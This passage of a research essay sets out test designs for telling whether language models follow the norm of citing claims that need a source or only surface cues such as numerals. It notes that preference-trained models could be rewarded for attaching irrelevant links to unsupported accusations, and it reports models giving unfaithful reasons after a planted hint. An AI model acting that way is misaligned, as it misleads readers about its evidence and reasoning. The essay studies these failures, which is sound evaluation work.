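where *s* is the general strength of the model behind each answer, *d* is the scaled difference between the answers in some feature, and *β* is how strongly that feature goes with winning. For the number of citations, *β* was 0.209. In a smaller analysis of about 800 conversations, *β* was 0.29 for claims that the cited page supported and 0.27 for claims to which it was irrelevant. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

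If two answers are otherwise equal, the one with one more unit of supported claims has a 57.2% chance of winning. For one more unit of irrelevant citations, the chance is 56.7%. The units are scaled differences, not single citations, so these figures don't prove that an irrelevant citation is worth almost exactly as much as a good one. The analysis is also correlational, and longer answers, which have more room for citations, won more often too.

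Still, voters probably don't distinguish well between citations that support a claim and citations that are merely present. They would have to open the cited page to know whether it supports the claim, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) notes that people rarely check Google's AI Overviews against their sources. The *SciArena* votes on scientific answers suggest that experts may be more careful.

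Developers can use such votes to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer, and then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. Suppose the language model has written that the mayor knew the bridge was unsafe, and has found no source for it. It could leave the sentence alone, remove it, or add a link to a page about the bridge that doesn't mention the mayor. A reward model trained on these votes would tend to score the version with the link highest. Removing the claim would shorten the answer, which also tends to lose votes. Training would therefore favour adding the link even if the language model had recognised that the claim needed a source.

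Such training would also do little to teach a model which claims need a source. If every relevant-looking citation gets a similar reward, the easiest citations to add are those for well-documented facts, such as the bridge's length.

*Search Arena* suggests combining models of human preference with objective measures, including whether citations match their claims. This would penalise the irrelevant link about the bridge. But a model rewarded for precision alone could avoid the penalty by not citing anything for the accusation. Rewarding recall as well would discourage that only if the grader recognised that the accusation needed a source.

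## How can the norm and the cue be told apart in a test?

Testing a model on more sentences like those it was trained on can't show whether it learned the citation norm or only the cues that go with it. Researchers need sentences for which the norm and the cues predict different answers.

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a well-known test on this principle in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). They suspected that models judging whether one sentence follows from another were mostly checking for shared words. In a standard training set, 2,158 examples supported that shortcut and only 261 contradicted it. The researchers wrote 30,000 new sentence pairs, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer for half of them. All four models they tested did well on ordinary data, but on the pairs where the shortcut fails, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, when guessing would give 50%. The 100 copies of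 BERT that differed so widely on "the doctor visited the lawyer" were tested on part of this set.

The new pairs might have been hard, so the researchers also tested people on some of them. Online workers were right 76% of the time, with about the same accuracy whichever answer was correct. The models' errors were almost all of one kind. A citation test needs the same comparison, because a model that is merely inaccurate will make mistakes in both directions, while one that relies on numerals will flag harmless numbers as needing a source and miss plainly worded accusations.

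### Crossing need with cue

The most direct design varies the need for a source and the cue independently. Two example sentences from Quaremba and colleagues show why this is necessary. One gives London's economic output in 2019 as £503 billion and needs a source. The other, from the plot summary of *Avatar*, describes scientists who control hybrid bodies and doesn't need one. A model could tell these apart by whether they need a source, but also by the numeral, the subject or the tense. To separate the need for a source from the presence of a numeral, a researcher would add a doubtful claim about London's economy without a number and a plot sentence with one.

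Suppose a model cites the four kinds of sentence at these rates:

| | Contains a numeral | No numeral |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a source | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Doesn't need a source | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The model responds to both the need for a source and the presence of a numeral. Needing a source raises the citing rate by 0.30 when there is a numeral and by 0.40 when there isn't, an average of 0.35. A numeral raises the rate by 0.40 when a source is needed and by 0.50 when one isn't, an average of 0.45. A model that followed the norm perfectly would have a need effect of 1 and a cue effect of 0, and a model that used only numerals would have the reverse.

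An ordinary test would hardly reveal the problem. If half the sentences need a source, and need and numeral agree in 90% of them, the model's accuracy is

0.45 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.855.

The last term uses 0.40 because the model correctly leaves uncited 40% of the sentences that contain a numeral but don't need a source. A model that ignored numerals and was right 85.5% of the time on every kind of sentence would get the same score. But the model in the table is right only 45% of the time, worse than guessing, on sentences that need a source but have no numeral, or have a numeral but need no source. On a test with equal numbers of all four kinds of sentence, its accuracy falls to 67.5%.

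This design can mislead because the sizes of the two effects depend on the examples chosen. If a researcher compares very obvious statistics with only mildly doubtful claims, the cue will look stronger than the need for a source. The difference between the effects equals the difference between the two middle rates, 0.60 and 0.50. With 250 sentences of each kind, chance alone could move that difference by about 0.09 either way, so it would be uncertain which effect is larger, although both would clearly be real.

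A test also needs to control for other cues, such as topic. Quaremba and colleagues measured how similar the mix of topics is between claims with and without citations. The similarity was 0.71 in English and 0.96 in German, on a scale where 1 means identical. An English test that crosses the need for a source only with numerals could therefore still leave topic as a clue.

In the mixed cases, a yes-or-no test can't separate shortcuts from ordinary mistakes, because the wrong answer is always the one the cue suggests. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of robots that follow instructions, counts attempts at the task suggested by a misleading visual cue separately from other failures. A citation test could similarly ask a model to place one footnote in a paragraph of five sentences. One sentence would need a source, another would contain a numeral that needs no source, and the other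 three would have neither feature. Choosing one of those three would be an ordinary mistake.

Recent models still fail crossed tests. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, researchers fine-tuned open models on facts from a database derived from Wikipedia, using a different sentence pattern for each subject area. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly in the familiar pattern but 40% in a pattern from another subject. The smallest, with 1 billion, fell similarly, from 93% to 42%. When the researchers kept the familiar pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the largest model still gave the original answer 93% of the time.

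### Changing the need without changing the sentence

The second design keeps the claim word for word and changes the context. "The mayor knew the bridge was unsafe before it opened" needs a source in an article about a real town, but not in a novel's plot summary. Similarly, a sentence in an article's opening may go without a footnote only if the body cites a source for it. A model that follows the norm should change its answer when the context changes, while one that relies on wording will give the same answer.

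Testing both versions matters because a model can get one of them right by always being cautious. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, start from a question that many chatbots got wrong: should I walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. But a model that says "drive" may just prefer driving. The researchers therefore change one fact, for instance by making the purpose of the trip to buy a gift card, and check whether the answer changes too. Applied to citations, their measure of selectivity is

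*S* = P(cites when a source is needed) − P(cites when it isn't).

A model that cites everything never misses a needed source, but its selectivity is 1 − 1 = 0. GPT-5.2 would score about 0.50 by this measure on the English claims it judged with the short prompt, although those claims weren't matched pairs.

Li and colleagues tested ten models on 100 such pairs. All ten scored higher on the version with the hidden requirement alone than on the paired score. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on that version, with a perfect score, but fell to fourth on the paired score because it also applied the requirement in 18% of cases where it didn't exist. GPT-5.4 had a selectivity of 0.61, against 0.87 for people. Stronger models have come out since, so the method matters more here than the ranking.

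In this design, the context could become a cue. A model could learn that the word "novel" means "no citation" and pass the test without considering the claim. One check is to delete the claim and see whether the answers stay the same. *Automatic Fake News Detection* (Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima, 2021) tried this with fact-checking models for political claims and found that the models most often did best when given only the evidence, without the claim. Another safeguard is to change the claim while keeping the context. For example, "The novel sold two million copies" needs a source even in an article about the novel.

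Extra context might also change an answer just by making the text longer. Li and colleagues control for this by comparing a clause that states the relevant fact with an irrelevant clause of the same length. A citation test could add "the mayor, who is still in office" to one version and "the mayor, who is rather tall" to the other.

Researchers can also edit the claim itself. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that experts make small changes that reverse the right answer. A model passes only if it gets every version right. The sentences in which the union president welcomed a pay rise and a pay cut would make a good pair, since the second claim needs stronger evidence. Models did up to 25% worse on the edited examples than on the original tests, and one person could produce 1,000 edited examples in about a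 week. But the researchers warn that while failing such a test shows that a model lacks the right rule, passing doesn't prove that it has the rule, because nobody can write every possible variation.

Edited examples can improve training too. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to reverse the verdicts of film reviews with as few changes as possible. A small network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on other original reviews and 55.7% on edited ones. After training on both kinds, it scored 81.7% and 92.0% respectively. The edits affected BERT less, even when it had trained only on original reviews.

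However, *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) argues that people tend to change only some of the features that matter. If everyone removed the need for a source by making a real mayor fictional, a model trained on the edited claims might learn that fiction affects whether a source is needed, but not that statistics or common knowledge do.

### Moving the tags

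The third design keeps the sentences the same and changes the markers. A researcher could show a model a paragraph about the bridge with a "citation needed" tag after the accusation, then with no tag, then with the tag after "People use bridges to cross rivers." If the model follows the norm, it should say the accusation needs a source all three times. If it follows markers, its answer will change when the tag is removed or moved.

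*PragMatch* (2026) used this method on models that judge whether a caption is sarcastic about a picture. The researchers inserted or hid verbal cues without changing how the caption related to the picture. In the strictest version, the cues pointed to the wrong answer for both members of a pair. Six of the eight set-ups scored lower than on the unaltered pairs. Two models barely reacted to added signs of sarcasm, but only because they answered "not sarcastic" to almost everything. A model that marks every sentence as needing a source would also seem unaffected by tags, so stable answers are a good sign only if the model also marks some sentences as not needing one.

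Wikipedia's tags further complicate the test because a tag can count as a challenge, which changes the correct answer. A model that starts asking for a source for the sentence about rivers may therefore be applying the rule. The researcher could avoid this problem by telling the model that faulty software placed the tags at random. A model that has learned the rule should then ignore them.

A cleaner version of the test keeps the footnote number in place and changes only the source. In one case, the inspection report records that the mayor received a warning, and in the other it gives only the bridge's dimensions. A model that has learned what citations are for should accept the first footnote and reject the second.

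### Another community or another rule

A fourth design could use Wikipedias in different languages, which share the requirement of verifiability but have different citation habits. German editors, for example, often list books at the end of an article. A detector trained on English Wikipedia might therefore predict German footnotes badly. If it still picked out the claims that German editors think need a source, that would be evidence that it had learned the norm. If it picked out only the kinds of sentence that English editors footnote, that would be evidence that it had learned a cue.

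Footnotes can't show whether a model has learned the norm or the cue, so the English-trained models' lower scores on other Wikipedias were hard to interpret. Researchers would have to ask editors of the other-language Wikipedia to judge the test sentences. They would also have to find out whether those editors apply the same rule as editors of the English Wikipedia.

*When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake news and sarcasm detectors, recommends testing transfer in both directions and checking whether a model starts giving nearly everything the same label, as Redi and colleagues' network did with political debates. It also recommends controlling for length, which matters for citations too because English claims labelled as needing a source are about 16% longer on average than the others in Quaremba and colleagues' data.

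In the fifth design, the researcher changes the rule instead of the community. One example is an encyclopedia whose readers can't watch films. They couldn't check a plot summary against the film, so Wikipedia's reason for exempting plot summaries from citation would no longer apply. A model that had learned the reasons behind the rules would start to mark plot summaries as needing sources, while one that had learned only editors' habits would still treat them as exempt.

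A test works better if it describes only the changed circumstances and lets the model work out which claims then need a source. An instruction to "cite every plot sentence" would be much easier to follow, since a model could obey it by recognising plot summaries.

Even success would be limited evidence, because it would show that a model can infer a rule from a stated purpose, not that it uses Wikipedia's rule unprompted. Failure could simply reflect how unevenly models respond to written guidelines. The researcher would also need to test both claims that need a source under the rule and claims that don't, because an unusual rule about sources could make a model cite more claims of both kinds. One prompt that Li and colleagues tried raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on questions where a hidden requirement applied, but slightly lowered its selectivity on their matched pairs.

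### Training twin models

The first five designs test finished models, so they can't show where a model's behaviour came from. To find that out, researchers could train three models on the same text and change only the tags. The first model would see Wikipedia's real tags, the second no tags, and the third the same number of tags in random places. If all three responded equally to need in a crossed test, the first model probably learned nothing useful about need from the real tags.

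If the first model did better than the others, that would still fit both readings, because real tags tend to accompany certain kinds of wording. To help separate the two, the researchers could train a fourth model on text where tags are swapped among sentences with the same surface cues. A tag might move from one sentence with a numeral and "claimed" to another with both. This would keep the link between tags and cues but mostly remove the link between tags and need. If the first model still had a larger need effect than the fourth, it would have learned something from the tags beyond those cues.

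Such a result would not prove that the model had learned the norm, because the swap preserves only the cues the researchers thought to include. The tag is also so rare that the effect could be too small to detect, so the researchers might have to train on heavily tagged articles. They would need several copies of each model, because the copies of BERT differed greatly despite being trained on the same data.

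McCoy and colleagues also changed the training data, adding 30,000 examples like those in their test, an increase of about 8%. Most of the models then did very well, so the same model designs could evidently learn the distinction from better data. But the new data could also create new shortcuts. When the researchers left out one kind of passive sentence, BERT got none of those sentences right, probably because it had learned from the remaining passives that the answer was always "no".

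### Looking inside the model

A language model represents each sentence as long lists of numbers. In the seventh design, a researcher trains a simple classifier on those numbers to separate claims that need a source from claims that don't. The classifier gives a direction along which the two groups differ, and the researcher can then shift the numbers along that direction as the model writes.

If the direction represents whether a claim needs a source, a version found using only sentences with statistics should also work on plainly worded accusations. Altering it should affect more than footnotes, since a writer who thinks a claim needs a source may also search for one or soften the wording. If the direction represents a cue, it will probably fail on sentences without that cue.

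The second step is important because a classifier can find information that a model never uses. It can also miss something that matters, as the simple classifier in the Pythia experiment did.

The main risk is that the labelled examples differ in something simpler than whether a claim needs a source. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) examines this problem in data for making a model's replies colder or warmer. A classifier given only features such as length, punctuation and pronouns could identify which of five warmth levels a reply had 43.1% of the time. The warmest reply was longer than the coldest in 79.5% of cases. A direction calculated from such data may partly represent length.

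The same study recommends checking for such giveaways before using the data. It cites work by Namjoo and colleagues on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Six simple features, measured without reading the question, separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.715. After the researchers removed the most revealing pairs, the AUC fell to 0.528, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Someone looking for a model's representation of whether a claim needs a source could check length and numerals in the same way, then remove the most revealing examples.

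### Checking stated reasons

The eighth design compares a model's reasons with its choices. Suppose the model asks for a source for the accusation against the mayor and explains that the claim could harm a living person. The researcher then makes the mayor a character in a novel, so the model should no longer ask for a source. If it still asks and gives a new reason, the first reason probably didn't decide its answer.

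But a claim can need a source for several reasons. If the mayor died in 1850, the accusation puts no living person at risk, though readers may still doubt it. The model would be right to keep asking for a source, so the researcher has to remove every good reason to ask for one before drawing a conclusion.

Researchers can also put a bad reason for an answer in the prompt. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes how models responded when "A famous professor thinks the solution is option C" was added to a question. They tended to choose C whether or not it was right, then justified the choice with unrelated reasoning. For citations, researchers could add that a senior editor wants a footnote on the sentence about rivers. If a model agreed and gave "this is a technical claim" as its reason, that reason would come from Wikipedia's list but have little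 to do with the model's choice.

A model's good explanation of when a claim needs a source is weak evidence that it has learned the norm, unless the explanation predicts what the model does next. A poor explanation is also weak evidence that it hasn't, because a model could apply a rule consistently without being able to describe it.

### When using a cue is reasonable

All these designs assume that researchers can say which features a model should ignore. *Competency Problems* (2021) argues that in any language understanding task, every correlation between a simple feature and the answer is spurious. On this view, numerals in a good citation dataset would appear equally often in claims that need a source and claims that don't.

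Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that such correlations can have different causes. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will tend to appear in positive reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" keeps the review positive, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" does not. Researchers can't see this difference from the correlations alone, so they have to know something about the task.

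*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) turns this into two measures. The probability of necessity is the chance that the right answer would change if a feature that is present were replaced. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature where it is absent would produce that answer. A feature that scores low on both is irrelevant, while one with high necessity and low sufficiency affects the answer but doesn't determine it alone.

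The word "claimed" has almost no effect on whether "The mayor claimed that the bridge was safe" needs a source, because the sentence would still need one with "said" instead. The number in "The bridge is 412 metres long" is necessary in that sentence, because without it the claim is only that the bridge is long, which anyone can see. But a number isn't sufficient in general, since "People have five fingers on each hand" needs no source.

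A researcher tests an irrelevant feature by changing it and checking that the model's answer stays the same, but tests a necessary feature by keeping it and changing the rest of the sentence. Joshi and colleagues found that removing necessary features from a model's internal representation badly hurt its performance, so a citation model that represents numerals internally isn't necessarily taking a shortcut.

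Another difficulty with keeping a feature while changing the rest is that the new sentences may be harder for unrelated reasons. Joshi and colleagues tested the model RoBERTa on two sets of sentence pairs. In both sets, the paired sentences share most of their words, but one doesn't follow from the other. RoBERTa was right on 56.2% of the pairs from McCoy and colleagues' test and 93.6% of the pairs from ordinary data. A citation test that includes numerals in sentences that don't need a source should therefore take some of those sentences from real articles, in case the invented ones are just strange.

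A model that tries to follow the norm may also have good reason to use an irrelevant cue when it is unsure. Suppose that half of all claims need a source, and that the presence or absence of a cue matches need in 90% of them. A model's reading of the claim is right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the cue. If it thinks a claim needs a source but the cue is absent, the odds that the claim really needs one are

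(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 0.44,

or a probability of about 31%. The best answer is to trust the cue and leave the claim uncited. If its reading were right 95% of the time, the probability would be about 68%, and it should trust its reading.

A cue effect in a crossed test may therefore come from sensible guessing. To check, the researcher can tell the model that the mayor is alive, what the accusation is and that the article has no source for it. The cue then adds no information, so its effect should shrink towards zero if the model was using it as evidence. If the effect stays at 0.45, the model is relying on a shortcut. The researcher could also tell the model that numerals are equally common among claims that need a source and claims that don't. But models that had learned to follow reward notes ignored a similar warning, so a model that understands the warning may still be unable to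 act on it.

### When editors disagree

Some claims have no single right answer, as the argument over radio antennas showed. Li and colleagues avoided such cases by keeping a scenario only if at least four of five people agreed on it and it met some other conditions. Of 141 candidates, 100 passed. This makes scoring clear, but a citation test built the same way would leave out many of the claims that editors argue about.

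It would be better to ask many editors about each claim and compare the model's answer with the spread of theirs. If 12 of 20 editors want a source, a "yes" from the model matches 60% of them, the most any yes-or-no answer can match. The model can instead give a probability, which suits a rule about whether someone is likely to challenge a claim. One possible score is the average of (*m* − *e*)² over all claims, where *m* is the model's probability that a claim needs a source and *e* is the share of editors who want one. Lower scores are better.

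Suppose the shares of editors who say a source is needed for three claims are 0.95, 0.60 and 0.10. A model that answers 1, 1 and 0 has a mean squared error of 0.058, and one that answers 0.90, 0.55 and 0.20 has an error of 0.005. Both models match the majority on every claim, but only the second reflects how divided the editors are on the middle one. The test would need many editors, because in a sample of 20, a true share of 60% could easily appear as anything from about 40% to 80%.

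A model could still match the spread by using cues, so the editors should also take the crossed test, since numerals may influence them too. If their cue effect were 0.15 and a model's were 0.45, only the difference of 0.30 would need explaining. Researchers could also vary the audience described in the test. If editors ask for more sources when writing for beginners than for engineers, the answers of a model that has learned the norm should change in the same direction.

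### Articles the model has already read

Models may have seen a Wikipedia article, with its footnotes, during training. A model that remembers the footnote after London's economic output can answer correctly without using either the norm or a cue. One way to detect this is to make the remembered answer wrong. For an opening sentence whose source is in the body, the researcher could delete the body text and the source. The sentence now needs its own footnote, but a model relying on memory will still treat it as exempt.

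New sentences avoid the problem, but if the town in them is invented, the model won't have seen it in training and may mark every claim about it as needing a source, as a reader reasonably might. Recent articles about real subjects are probably better, as long as the researcher checks that they are newer than the model's training data.

Researchers also have to avoid adjusting a test to the models they plan to examine. Li and colleagues recorded a digital fingerprint of each batch of scenarios before any model had answered it, so that others could confirm the scenarios had not changed. Later models could still train on the scenarios once they are public. To prevent that, the researchers would have to keep some of the test private.

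### What researchers have tried on sourcing

Researchers have applied the transfer design to sourcing more fully than any other design. For each of the eight designs, the table lists a related experiment and what it left out.

| Design | Related experiment | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Cross need with cue | Ando and Harada measured choices of tagged sentences and of sentences with numbers | They reported the two separately |
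| Change the context | Baigutanova and colleagues removed the neighbouring sentences | The need for a source did not change |
| Move the markers | Khurana and colleagues put citations beside claims | They asked whether claims were true, not whether they needed a source |
| Change the community | Quaremba and colleagues tested English-trained models on other Wikipedias | Editors of those Wikipedias did not judge the claims |
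| Change the rule | Quaremba and colleagues put reasons for citing in a prompt | The reasons were Wikipedia's own |
| Train twin models | Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model on reliable and unreliable strings | They did not use Wikipedia's tags |
| Alter a representation | Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked for traces of the strings inside a model | They did not look for need |
| Check stated reasons | Redi and colleagues trained a model to predict editors' reasons | They did not change the reason to see whether the decision changed |

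The crossed test would be one of the easiest to complete. Ando and Harada could start with the judgements they already have, by picking out the pairs in which one sentence has a "citation needed" tag but no number and the other has a number but no tag. The tag only roughly indicates whether a sentence needs a source, so editors would still have to judge the sentences afresh. If 1,000 sentences took about as long to write as the contrast sets did, most of the work would be the editors' judging.
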